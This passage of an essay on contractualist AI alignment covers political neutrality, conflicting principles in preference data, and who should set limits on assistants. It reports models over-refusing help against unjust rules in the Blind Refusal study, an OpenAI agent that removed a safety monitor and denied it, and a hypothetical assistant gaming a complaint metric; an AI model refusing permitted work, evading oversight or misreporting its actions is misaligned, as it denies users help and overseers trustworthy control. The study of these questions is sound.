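| Argues for the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| Default | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |

The balanced answer was best under the rule on 60% of the issues, and no other type was best on more than 15%. People approved of it almost as much as an answer that agreed with them, with an average drop of less than 10%. Four of the five default models leaned liberal. Grok's defaults were almost equally popular with both sides, but on 19 of the 20 issues some other answer would have pleased one side more without pleasing the other less.

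Abortion was a harder case, where conservatives' approval fell by 26% when they read the balanced answer instead of one that took their side. Liberals' approval fell by 14% on police funding. Stray and colleagues attribute these drops to disapproval of including the other side at all. One participant wrote of school vouchers that "There are not two sides of this coin". She can ask for a different answer for herself, but wanting nobody else to read the case for vouchers is an external preference, and it shouldn't affect what other users are told.

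Contractualists will like that the method gives each side equal weight regardless of its size, which protects a small group as much as a large one. But people can disapprove of an answer without having a reasonable objection to it, for example because it contains an awkward truth. Stray still expects approval to encourage accuracy, because each side will object to errors that help its opponents. That is plausible where both sides care about accuracy, but the 2026 study didn't test it because it used questions of value.

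Someone also has to decide which sides to include. Stray would include positions that many people hold or that have consequences for many people, and thinks three to five groups may be the practical maximum. He would normally leave out the case for a flat earth, but would include it for a user who believes the earth is flat, hoping that the case for a round earth will persuade her. He admits that an adversary could make a fringe view look popular by planting material in a model's training data. He also accepts that neutrality can be unjust when one side has far more power. If a town is debating whether a religious minority may worship, an answer that both sides approve of equally may concede too much to those who want to forbid it.

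Developers use other standards. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes training a model to treat opposing views with equal depth, engagement and quality of analysis. This standard is easier to check automatically, but it doesn't cover whether people who hold those views recognise them in the answer. Stanford HAI's *Toward Political Neutrality in AI* (2025) argues that true neutrality is impossible and describes eight techniques for approximating it. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* commits ChatGPT to being objective by default, "with the user in control".

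The distinction between a default and a request settles many cases. A student who asks for a speech against vouchers knows it will be one-sided, and supporters of vouchers can't reasonably object, since they can ask for a speech too. They could reasonably object if she asked an open question and received the same speech. So the assistant should give both sides by default and argue for one on request, without making up facts in either case.

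### Matters of taste

One user wants her shopping list in rhyme, and another likes long sentences with three adjectives to every noun. Nobody else has any reason to object, so the assistant should do as they ask and not slip in better prose for their own good.

People can dispute whether a request concerns only taste. A landlord who likes all capitals may have his own notes written that way, but in a letter about unpaid rent they could frighten a tenant. Developers can also impose their own taste. An assistant that tones down a user's gory ghost story because its developer wants a wholesome image favours the developer over the user, even if she never notices.

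### When principles are silent and when they conflict

With a rhyming shopping list, the principles are *indifferent*, meaning every option is acceptable and none is better than another under them, so the user's preference can decide. Principles can also leave a question open because they *conflict*, and it is easy to mistake this for the same freedom to follow the user's preference.

Suppose two flatmates share an assistant. One asks it whether the other's cough is contagious, and it knows her diagnosis. Honesty favours telling him, but her privacy favours silence. If the user's preference broke the tie, he would win only because he was the one asking. Gabriel and Keeling cite honesty and privacy as values that it may be wrong to balance at all, because privacy is a matter of rights. The assistant has to consider the burdens on each person instead. It would probably decline to discuss her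 health with him, but would urge her to tell him if he is in danger.

An AI can safely let the user settle some conflicts between principles. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who says she is tired and can't concentrate. One principle favours telling her accurately what might be wrong, which could include a brain tumour. Another favours sending her to a doctor, and a third favours keeping her calm. All three exist for her benefit, so she can reasonably decide how much she wants to hear.

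Buyl and colleagues measured how often principles agree in the data that developers use to train chatbots. They took 2,354 pairs of answers from the harmlessness part of Anthropic's HH-RLHF and 16,422 from PKU-SafeRLHF, two public datasets in which people had compared the answers in each pair. For each of 21 principles, such as "be helpful", "avoid harm" and "protect free speech", they had GPT-4o judge which answer in each pair followed the principle better, or choose neither.

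| | HH-RLHF | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|
| *Consensus*: at least one principle favours an answer and none favours the other | about 51% | about 39% |
| *Conflict*: at least two principles favour different answers | about 16% | about 14% |
| *Indifference*: no principle favours either answer | about 33% | about 47% |

The principles did not determine which answer was better in about half of the first dataset and three-fifths of the second, so the people comparing the answers had to decide. Buyl and colleagues call this freedom *discretion* and devised several measures of how people and models use it.

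*Arbitrariness* is the share of consensus cases in which a rater picks the answer that goes against the principles. For the human raters it was 28.9% in HH-RLHF and 14.4% in PKU-SafeRLHF. Some of those choices may have been sensible, since a model's reading of 21 short principles is open to question. GPT-4o's score of below 1% means little because it was compared with its own judgements.

*Supremacy* is how often a rater sides with one principle when it conflicts with another. From these rates, Buyl and colleagues work out a weight $w$ for each principle, much as chess federations work out ratings from wins and losses. The chance that principle $c$ beats principle $d$ is

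$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w_c - w_d)}}$$

so a principle whose weight is higher by 1 wins about 73% of the time. The HH-RLHF raters gave the most weight to rejecting conspiracy theories, racism and sexism, and cruelty. They gave the least to helpfulness, obedience and free speech, which is unsurprising in data about harmlessness.

*Discrepancy* measures how much two rankings of the principles differ, from 0% if they are identical to 100% if one reverses the other. Reward models, which learn to predict the raters' choices, came fairly close to the HH-RLHF raters, at 14% and 21%. But when Buyl and colleagues used those reward models to train two chatbots, the chatbots' discrepancies were 71% and 44%, slightly worse than before the training. These were small models, and bigger developers may do better. Still, a developer can't assume that a chatbot has picked up the raters' priorities just because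 its reward model has.

The large share of indifferent cases is the most interesting result for a two-tier design, but not all of them should be left to users' preferences. If two answers give a burglar equally good advice, the principles don't favor either, and the assistant should give neither. A list of 21 principles is also bound to miss things. But where both answers were acceptable, a rater's taste decided the matter for every later user, although no principle required this. A two-tier design would return those choices to users.

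*Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (Razeghi, 2026) builds on this study to argue that a list of principles can never be enough. Someone has to decide what to do when principles conflict or are too broad to settle a case, and when the facts are unclear. The paper draws on hermeneutics, the theory of interpretation, in which applying a general rule to a case is part of working out what the rule means. A label that marks one answer as better doesn't record which principle was overridden, so nobody can recover the judgement from the data.

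He also concludes that a test offering an assistant two ready-made answers can't show how often it would respond to an unclear request by asking a question, answering tentatively, refusing, or offering part of what the user wanted. The more the assistant's own answers differ from the ready-made ones, the less such a test may reveal about how it behaves in use. In a long conversation, an early decision about what a principle requires also affects later ones.

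Razeghi is right that more principles won't remove the need for judgement, but that doesn't make every reading equally good. A contractualist interprets a principle by asking whom it protects and from what, which is how the ban on false names came to allow for the woman in hiding. Two careful people could still disagree about the result, so his suggestion that systems record why they let one principle override another is sensible.

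### Refusing to help people break bad rules

Many of the principles that models have learned concern obeying other people's rules. Some of those rules are fair, but others can't be justified to the people they burden. *Blind Refusal* (Pattison, Manuali and Lazar, 2026) tested whether models can tell the difference when a user asks for help getting around a rule.

The researchers had a model write 1,290 requests involving rules set by authorities ranging from national governments to landlords and families. In the control cases, the rule was fair. In the others, it was "defeated" for one of four kinds of reason: the authority had no right to impose it, its content was unjust or absurd, someone was applying it unfairly, or the user had a compelling reason for an exception. One defeated rule was a housing policy that discriminated by family status. Automated checks removed cases in which a moderate,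 impartial person would not see the injustice at once. The researchers then sent the requests to 18 configurations of models from seven families, and GPT-5.4 classified the answers without being told which model had produced them. Two human reviewers agreed closely with its judgements about whether an answer helped.

Across 19,430 answers about defeated rules, the models failed to help 75.4% of the time. That figure includes both flat refusals and sympathetic answers that didn't help the user do what she had asked about. The models helped with 24.6% of the defeated rules and 4.2% of the fair ones, so they were somewhat sensitive to the difference. Some of their caution might be because many requests called for knowledge that could be dangerous in itself, but when Pattison and colleagues excluded those requests, the models still declined 59.6% of the rest.

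The GPT-5.4 family helped against only 8–11% of defeated rules, while Grok-4 helped against 58%. Grok-4 also helped against a third of the fair rules, so it was mostly just more permissive. Claude and Gemini were best at telling the two kinds of rule apart, but no model both helped often against defeated rules and rarely helped against fair ones.

In 57.5% of the cases with defeated rules, the models discussed whether the rule deserved to be obeyed, but they often still refused. Lazar, in *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, concludes that post-training is at fault, rather than the models' ability to understand. The evidence partly supports him, but 57.5% is probably too high because GPT-5.4 used a looser standard than the human reviewers for what counted as a discussion.

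A better reason for caution than the models' apparent deference to authority is that a real assistant hears only one side of the story. In the study, the user's description of the rule is always true, but some real tenants who complain of an absurd rule will leave out the fire regulations behind it. Neighbours who depend on a fair rule could reasonably reject a principle that let assistants help anyone who calls the rule unjust, and a tenant under a discriminatory rule could reasonably reject one that made assistants refuse everyone. A better principle would have the assistant consider what would happen if the user's account were wrong. It could then help fairly readily against a rule about the colour of front doors, but ask for more information before helping with one about gas boilers. It is unknown whether models would manage this, because Pattison and colleagues left out rules that reasonable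 people might defend.

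## Who sets the limits

A rule can be sensible and still come from someone with no right to impose it. Pattison and colleagues counted this lack of authority among the reasons people may not have to obey a rule, and it applies to companies that write rules for AI as much as to landlords.

Suppose a developer decides that its assistant will check a clinic's booking page no more than once every 15 minutes. The assistant's users and patients who phone the clinic may all think this limit is fair, but they can still ask why a software company, perhaps in another country, gets to decide how their clinic shares out cancelled appointments. Conversely, a town council might vote, after a proper debate, to let assistants hold slots under false names. The council may well have the standing to make rules for the town's clinics, but patients could reasonably reject this one.

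The contractualist test assesses whether a limit is justifiable but doesn't settle who has the standing to set it. Standing matters least where the test gives a clear result. A developer needs nobody's permission to stop its assistant from inventing patients, just as a locksmith needs none to refuse to help a burglar. But the test often leaves several acceptable answers. A clinic may use a queue or a lottery, and checking every 10 minutes may be about as fair as checking every 15. Someone then has to choose for everybody, including people who had good reasons to want something else.

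### Principles from a fair process

In his 2020 paper, Gabriel looked for fair principles rather than true ones, and discussed three ways of finding them. One is to look for an overlapping consensus, perhaps on human rights, among people with different beliefs. Another is the philosopher John Rawls's *veil of ignorance*, behind which people choose principles without knowing what position they will occupy. The third is to combine people's views by voting or by other methods from social choice theory.

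*A Matter of Principle?* (Gabriel and Keeling, 2025) goes further and proposes that an AI should follow whatever principles come out of fair processes. It criticises two common targets for alignment: following people's intentions, and being helpful, honest and harmless. It argues that both are incomplete because they give too little guidance to a system that works in many settings and affects several parties. (Nobody could work out a checking interval for the clinic from the words "helpful" and "harmless".) It also argues that both lack the right kind of justification, because neither properly accounts for the need to justify an AI's conduct to the people it affects.

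*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* makes a similar argument, drawing a parallel with democracy. It favours principles that emerge from fair social deliberation and that people actively endorse, and it allows them to vary with local customs and the practice in question. This suits the clinic well, because patients in a town where people usually walk in and wait might settle on quite different rules for assistants from those in a town where everyone books appointments.

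The town council is a harder case for this view, because it followed a fair process and still produced a bad rule. Gabriel and Keeling might reply that a process which ignored the waiting patients' claims was not fair after all. But then somebody has to judge the strength of those claims before deciding whether the process was fair, and the contractualist test is one way to do that. It seems better to use both, with the test excluding rules that somebody could reasonably reject and the public choosing among the rest through a fair process. This is the same two-tier structure at a higher level, where the public makes the choice instead of a user.

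The veil of ignorance is the process with the most direct experimental support. Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, ran five studies with 2,508 participants. People played a wood-gathering game in which some had fields full of trees and others had few. They chose a principle for an AI helper, either to help the players already doing well, which raised the group's total, or to help those doing worst. Participants who did not know their own position more often chose to help the worst-off, and more often endorsed their choice on reflection. Weidinger and colleagues attribute this to greater concern for fairness, not to politics or attitudes to risk.

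So the procedure changes what people choose, in a direction most contractualists would welcome. But the researchers wrote the options in advance. In a real dispute, whoever writes the options has much of the power, and someone who can choose only between two principles may be unable to propose a third.

A system can still be misaligned even if its principles were chosen fairly. In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, LaCroix (2026) borrows a framework from economics about people who delegate work to an agent, and locates misalignment in three places: whose interests count, how well the system's formal objective captures them, and how much people can see of what the system does. Improving one does not necessarily improve the others. For example, the patients and users might agree on a 15-minute interval, but the developer might train the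 assistant to minimise complaints from clinics. If clinics rarely notice the traffic, the assistant could learn to check every second, and the patients would have no way of finding out. LaCroix concludes that institutions have to keep managing misalignment, and that affected communities need ways to contest how they do it.

### Why should a dissenter accept the result?

Schuster and Kilov (2025), in *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment*, apply this question to the methods that developers already use. They consider AI that makes contested decisions about people across a whole society, such as who gets a donor organ. Many citizens will reasonably think some of its decisions wrong, but they could still have one of two kinds of reason to accept those decisions. An *epistemic* reason is that the system is likely to be morally right, which is similar to a passenger's reason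 for deferring to a pilot. A *political* reason is that the decision came from a legitimate procedure, as when voters accept an election their candidate lost.

This standard is deliberately low. It requires only that there is some good reason to accept a decision, even if someone could reasonably reject it. Schuster and Kilov argue that crowdsourcing, learning from human feedback and constitutional AI all fail to meet the standard.

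The epistemic case for crowdsourcing relies on the Condorcet jury theorem. Suppose each of $n$ people, with $n$ odd, independently has a probability $p$ of judging a question correctly. The probability that the majority is right is

$$P = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k} p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

If 101 people are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 98% of the time, which is why crowds can label photographs so well. But if each person is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 2% of the time, and adding more people makes it even more likely to be wrong.

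Schuster and Kilov imagine a system that recognises blurry pictures of Barack Obama but struggles even with clear ones of Kevin Rudd, a former Australian prime minister, because the people who labelled its data didn't know him. Testers can discover this flaw because they know who is in the pictures. Nobody can run an equivalent test on whether a self-driving car should endanger an old person to protect a young one. If a culture undervalues the old, the people whose judgements are used to train an AI may share that bias, and a person who thinks they do has no epistemic reason to defer to the AI.

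The political case is no stronger. If citizens hold a referendum on whether a history of drug abuse should affect someone's place on the transplant list, they can debate a definite proposal and know what their votes mean. When crowdworkers judge hundreds of imaginary patients and a model learns from the results, nobody can predict the resulting policy or tell how any one answer affected it. Schuster and Kilov doubt that this counts as collective decision-making.

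When a model learns from human feedback, merging the raters' judgements into one score treats dissent as noise and tends to favour the majority view. The raters may also not represent a majority of any wider group. Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023), in *Personalisation within bounds*, call this the "tyranny of the crowdworker". In one project they cite, five contractors supplied half of the data, and in another about 20 workers supplied 80%.

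Under constitutional AI, a model learns to criticise and revise its answers according to a written list of principles, which makes the values easier to see. But suppose citizens voted on every principle for an AI that advises judges, and it then recommended long prison sentences for minor drug offences because it had learned to put the common good above the needs of marginalised communities. Schuster and Kilov point out that although the citizens chose the principles' wording, they had no control over how the model learned to apply them.

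This argument may rule out too much. Voters who approve a sentencing law don't know how judges will interpret it either, and few people think that makes the law illegitimate. The difference is that judges give reasons and higher courts can overrule them. If that difference is what matters, the problem is less how people choose the principles than what they can do afterwards if the results are bad. A developer could also show citizens a few hundred sample decisions before release and let them revise the principles, which would help with the cases in the sample.

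The argument is also weaker against some limits than others. Everyone has reason to accept a principle that nobody could reasonably reject, so the argument does little to undermine the ban on false names. When a designer leaves a matter to each user, as with the choice of a doctor, nobody has to settle it for the whole population. The argument therefore applies mainly when one answer has to apply to everybody and reasonable people want different ones.

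### Developers

The companies that make AI models currently set most of the limits. OpenAI does this through the Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI announced on October 29, 2026 a revision that reorganised the Spec around five values but kept the order of authority. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI writes the Spec and sets the limits, businesses that build applications work within them, and users direct the model subject to both.

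Some rules are harder to change than others. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) separates a small set of hard rules from a larger set of defaults.

| Type of rule | Who can set it aside | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hard rule | Only OpenAI, by changing the Spec | No help with making a bomb |
| Stronger default | A business or user who gives an explicit instruction | Objectivity |
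| Guideline | A business or user, even by implication | Tone and style |

A user can choose to have the model insult her for fun, though it wouldn't do so by default. Objectivity is a stronger default, so that the model doesn't start telling her what she seems to want to hear.

Anyone at OpenAI can propose a change, and staff from several departments approve the final text. OpenAI reports that dozens of people have written parts of it and that they often reach agreement once someone writes down the trade-off precisely. The company keeps the hard rules few because it expects AI to become as basic to society as the internet, and it wants to restrict intellectual freedom only where it thinks it must. It also does not want its models to pursue the good of humanity on their own initiative. If OpenAI trained them to decide which instructions to obey based on its own view of what is good for society,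 the company would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level".

The best case for letting developers set the limits is practical. They see how people use the models and can quickly change a rule that does harm. Published rules also let outsiders tell whether a model's behavior is a fault or a policy. If an assistant refuses to help someone plan a tobacco company, that person can check the Spec and find that the assistant should have helped.

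The main problem with letting AI companies set the limits is that they have interests of their own. One of the three goals in the Spec's preamble, as it stood in March, was to maintain OpenAI's licence to operate. That is a sensible goal for a company, and users would lose something if regulators shut it down. But the same goal could justify a limit that only spares the company bad headlines, and a user restricted by that limit could reasonably reject it. She can at least move to a competitor, an option that isn't open to a patient who keeps losing appointments to other people's assistants, because he isn't a customer.

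Outsiders have little say in such decisions, as a small change in October shows. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, noticed that the principle on controlling and communicating side effects had moved from the root level, which only OpenAI can change, to the level that users can explicitly override. Mowshowitz regrets the move but reports an AI model's opinion that it makes no functional difference, given what users could already do. That may be right, since other hard rules still forbid serious harm, but side effects often fall on people other than the user. In a two-tier design, a rule that protects those people belongs among the limits, and users should not be able to waive it.

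Anthropic divides authority in much the same way. Under the constitution it published in January 2026, the company sets the outer limits for its Claude models, businesses can adjust Claude's behaviour within them, and users can adjust it further where the businesses allow. Neither businesses nor users can lift a few hard constraints. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026) puts more weight than OpenAI does on explaining the reasons behind its guidance, and Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's rules of action. Relying on character gives the model more room to interpret the limits, which helps in cases nobody foresaw but makes it harder for an outsider to predict where the model will stop.

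Both companies admit that their models don't always behave as their documents describe. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, notes that a week before the revision, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so. Kembery, Lambert and colleagues (2026), in *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs*, found little outside guidance for companies writing such documents. They offered their own guidance and listed eight open problems.

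### States

Laws can set limits that apply regardless of a developer's own rules. Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned using AI to infer people's emotions at work or in schools, except for medical or safety reasons. Suppose a clinic manager wants software that tracks her receptionists' moods from their voices so she can send home those who sound unhappy. The Act prohibits this even if the vendor's policy allows it. The ban is also easy to justify to the receptionists, who have reason not to want their employer monitoring their feelings all day and can't easily refuse.

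Legislatures have a better claim than companies to set limits, because citizens can vote legislators out and courts can review what legislatures do. Legislatures can also bind every developer at once, which no single developer can do. If one company limits its assistant to checking every 15 minutes and its rival doesn't, users who want appointments will switch to the rival, and the careful company will lose customers without helping the patients on the telephone.

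But a law applies only within a country's borders, while people elsewhere may bear some of the burdens. Majorities can also be unjust, as when a town wants to keep a religious minority from worshipping. And governments use AI, so the body that makes the rules is sometimes also the user they would restrain.

Anthropic sought assurances that the US government would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that a parallel designation, under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. But on September 25 an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a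 security risk. *The Next Web* reported that on October 13 Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, described the ruling as still in place in mid-November.

Both sides can reasonably claim a say. An elected government decides how to defend the country, and a commander has good reason to be wary of a tool whose maker might change how it behaves. A company may decline work that it thinks would wrong people. These claims are more compatible than they appear from the lawsuit. A company that refuses to supply a surveillance tool decides only what it will do itself, and the government can look for another supplier. Neither decision settles what the state may do to its citizens. The people under surveillance have the most at stake in that question, but they were not a party to the contract. A statute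 or a constitutional ruling would give them a limit that did not depend on which company won the next contract or on that company's opinions.

### Members of the public

If neither companies nor governments are entirely trustworthy, a developer could ask the people affected to help set the limits. Anthropic tried this in 2023 in its Collective Constitutional AI project. As Schuster and Kilov recount, about 1,000 American adults, chosen to be roughly representative in age, gender, income and geography, helped write rules for a chatbot. They could vote on existing statements or add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, an average of 34 each.

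Most statements had wide support, but the votes revealed two groups that disagreed on questions such as whether an AI should put the needs of marginalised communities first and whether it should rank the common good above individual rights. Anthropic trained one model on the public's principles and another on its own. The first model showed less bias across nine social categories and did about as well on tests of language and mathematics.

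The experiment showed that a developer can turn public input into a working model without making it worse. It did less to show that the participants had the authority to set the model's limits, since they were all American and people use the model in many countries. The constitution also kept the statements that had broad support across the two groups. This protects each group from being outvoted, but it leaves the model without guidance on matters where one side has to give way, so the developer decides those by default through training.

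OpenAI ran a similar consultation and reported the results in August 2025. It asked more than 1,000 people around the world how its models should behave, compared their views with the Model Spec, and changed the Spec in some of the places where they differed. The company chose which changes to make, so this was closer to market research than to a vote. According to Constantin, OpenAI again asked the public where they disagree with the balance it has struck with the October 2026 revision.

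Asking people which answer they prefer can also miss what they object to. *Beyond Preferences*, which derives principles by keeping those that best predict people's choices, gives an example. A user wrote to a chatbot in nonsense words, and both candidate answers politely asked for clarification. A rater preferred the longer one. The choice alone might suggest that chatbots should give more detail, but the rater wrote that the shorter answer sounded snarky and dismissive. For a contractualist, the explanation is the useful part, because an objection to a principle has to be a reason.

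The method uses two sources. In the HelpSteer2 dataset, raters compared answers and explained their choices. In PRISM, a survey that Kirk later led, 1,500 people from 75 countries described how AI should behave in general. The HelpSteer2 explanations were mostly about whether answers were direct and correct, while tone, fairness and safety came up much more often in PRISM. *Beyond Preferences* attributes the gap to the raters' experience, since people seldom have reason to complain about vile answers from a model that developers have already trained not to give them. A designer who learned limits only from everyday feedback could therefore miss the most important ones.

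The researchers also tried to keep small groups from being left out. They grouped the PRISM statements by similarity, using a method designed to represent groups in proportion to their size, and assumed that each cluster should stand for at least three statements. In a survey, participants strongly preferred the resulting constitution to one inferred from choices alone, both for themselves and for governing AI widely. They also found it more morally grounded, coherent and pluralistic. Models trained on the two constitutions scored about the same on benchmarks, though the first emphasized ethics, safety and non-discrimination noticeably more.

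This is good evidence that reasons produce better principles than choices alone, but weaker evidence that the principles are fair, because a majority can prefer a list that some people strongly object to. Language models also rewrote people's statements at the start of the process and summarised them at the end, so a participant might not recognise her view in the result.

### Agreement worked out by the model

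A developer could have the model work out what people would agree to instead of surveying them, as resource-rational contractualism suggests it sometimes should. One advantage is that a model can consider people who could never answer a survey, such as a baby or a patient who is too ill. It can also help with moral argument. *Justice After Identity* (2026) grants that models can compare principles, produce counterexamples, point out inconsistent judgements and restate a conflict from several perspectives.

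The same paper warns that models may write a polished reconciliation where people still disagree, or fall back on safe abstractions that never settle whose interests must give way. Suppose the clinic asks a model for a policy that patients with and without assistants would both accept. It might propose that assistants "use the booking system responsibly and respect everyone's access to care". Both groups would accept that, but the receptionist still wouldn't know whether an assistant may check the page every second.

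The clinic could guard against this by requiring any proposed agreement to specify an interval and who loses by it, so that patients could see what they were supposed to have accepted. But patients took no part in an agreement that the model only imagines, so it gives them no political reason to accept it. It gives them an epistemic reason only if the model reliably judges other people's objections. Because the developer trained the model, patients would be right to want a second opinion if the developer also profits from frequent checking. Gabriel and Franklin suggest putting impartial deliberation at the centre. This would give the model a better question to answer, but its answer would not mean that anyone had consented.

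A simulated agreement is more useful as a draft. The clinic could publish it and ask patients where it misrepresents them. Most people would find that much easier to answer than how to design a booking system.

### The three tiers of Kirk and colleagues

In 2023, Kirk and colleagues proposed an early division of this authority for chatbots that adapt to each user's tastes and values. They worried that such chatbots might harm individuals, for example by confirming their biases, and harm society by giving its members different information. Their policy has three tiers. National or supranational bodies set restrictions that nobody below them can change. The company that provides the model may add its own restrictions or requirements, and users then tailor the model within those limits.

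Let $L$ be the set of actions that the law permits, $D$ the set that the developer permits, and $u(a)$ the value the user puts on action $a$. The assistant chooses

$$a^* = \arg\max_{a \in L \cap D} u(a)$$

This is the two-tier rule with the upper tier shared between the law and the developer, so the stricter limit always applies. If a developer allows something harmful, the law can forbid it. But if an overcautious developer refuses to help with something legal, such as a fertility clinic or a ghost story, a permissive law doesn't help the user. The scheme therefore protects people from limits that are too loose much better than from ones that are too tight. Competition between developers helps a little, unless they are all overcautious about the same things. A legislature could also protect users by requiring a minimum of latitude, for instance by forbidding developers to refuse people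 service because of their religion.

In 2023 public chatbots such as ChatGPT had little personalisation, and Kirk and colleagues wanted a policy in place before it arrived. The lower tiers have since developed quickly. ChatGPT now has custom instructions and memory, and Newsroom America reports that the October Spec includes new guidance on how the model should use conversations and memories to understand what people want. OpenAI has in effect split the middle tier in two by letting businesses that build applications restrict their users further. The top tier has developed less evenly. The EU has bans that apply in all its member states, but much of the world still relies on the limits that companies choose.

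The scheme leaves out people who are affected by the model but are neither its users nor citizens of the state that regulates it. A European law may protect a patient in Lisbon from an American company's assistant, but a patient in a country without such a law depends on the company having considered people like her.

### Should users have a say over the limits?

A single user can't be able to lift a limit, because a limit she could switch off would only be a default. But there is reason to give users as a group some say, because they suffer most of the harm when limits are too tight and they know things that a developer doesn't. For example, the nurse with unpredictable shifts is the person most likely to notice that a rule of one booking per patient doesn't work.

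The people who use AI assistants shouldn't set the limits alone. Suppose 70 of a clinic's 100 patients have assistants, and those 70 vote to let the assistants check for cancelled appointments every second. The other 30 would lose nearly every cancelled slot because of a vote they had no part in. Letting all 100 vote would be fairer, but the measure could still pass by 70 votes to 30, and the 30 would still bear the heavier burden. A vote is a proper way to choose between checking every ten minutes and every 15, since nobody could reasonably reject either, and everyone who uses the clinic should have a vote on that.

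Few people want to vote on checking intervals, however. Schuster and Kilov doubt that ordinary citizens should have this burden, and their own proposal is modeled on unelected officials whose decisions people already accept. The engineer who decides which safety features go into a car is unelected, but can give reasons that other people can challenge and works under regulations that elected bodies can change. They think neither condition is enough alone, but together the two may give people good reason to accept a decision they believe is mistaken.

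For assistants, this would mean that a climber who was refused a route plan could ask why, receive the actual reason, and then complain to a body outside the company. If she was right, that body would change the rule for every climber instead of only making an exception for her. Schuster and Kilov insist that the reasons an AI gives should match the process that produced its decision. They compare the ideal to a wise judge, as opposed to a clever lawyer who can defend anything, and admit that it will take new technology as well as new institutions. An appeals body would also need some defence against assistants that can quickly write thousands of complaints.

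The right to complain would help users more than other people. A climber knows that the assistant refused her, and she can usually press a button beside the answer to report it as a bad one. A patient who phones at nine and learns that a cancelled appointment has been taken doesn't know that an assistant booked it at one second past eight. She can't object to a rule she doesn't know about, so the clinic or the developer would first have to publish how often assistants check the page and what share of the appointments they get.
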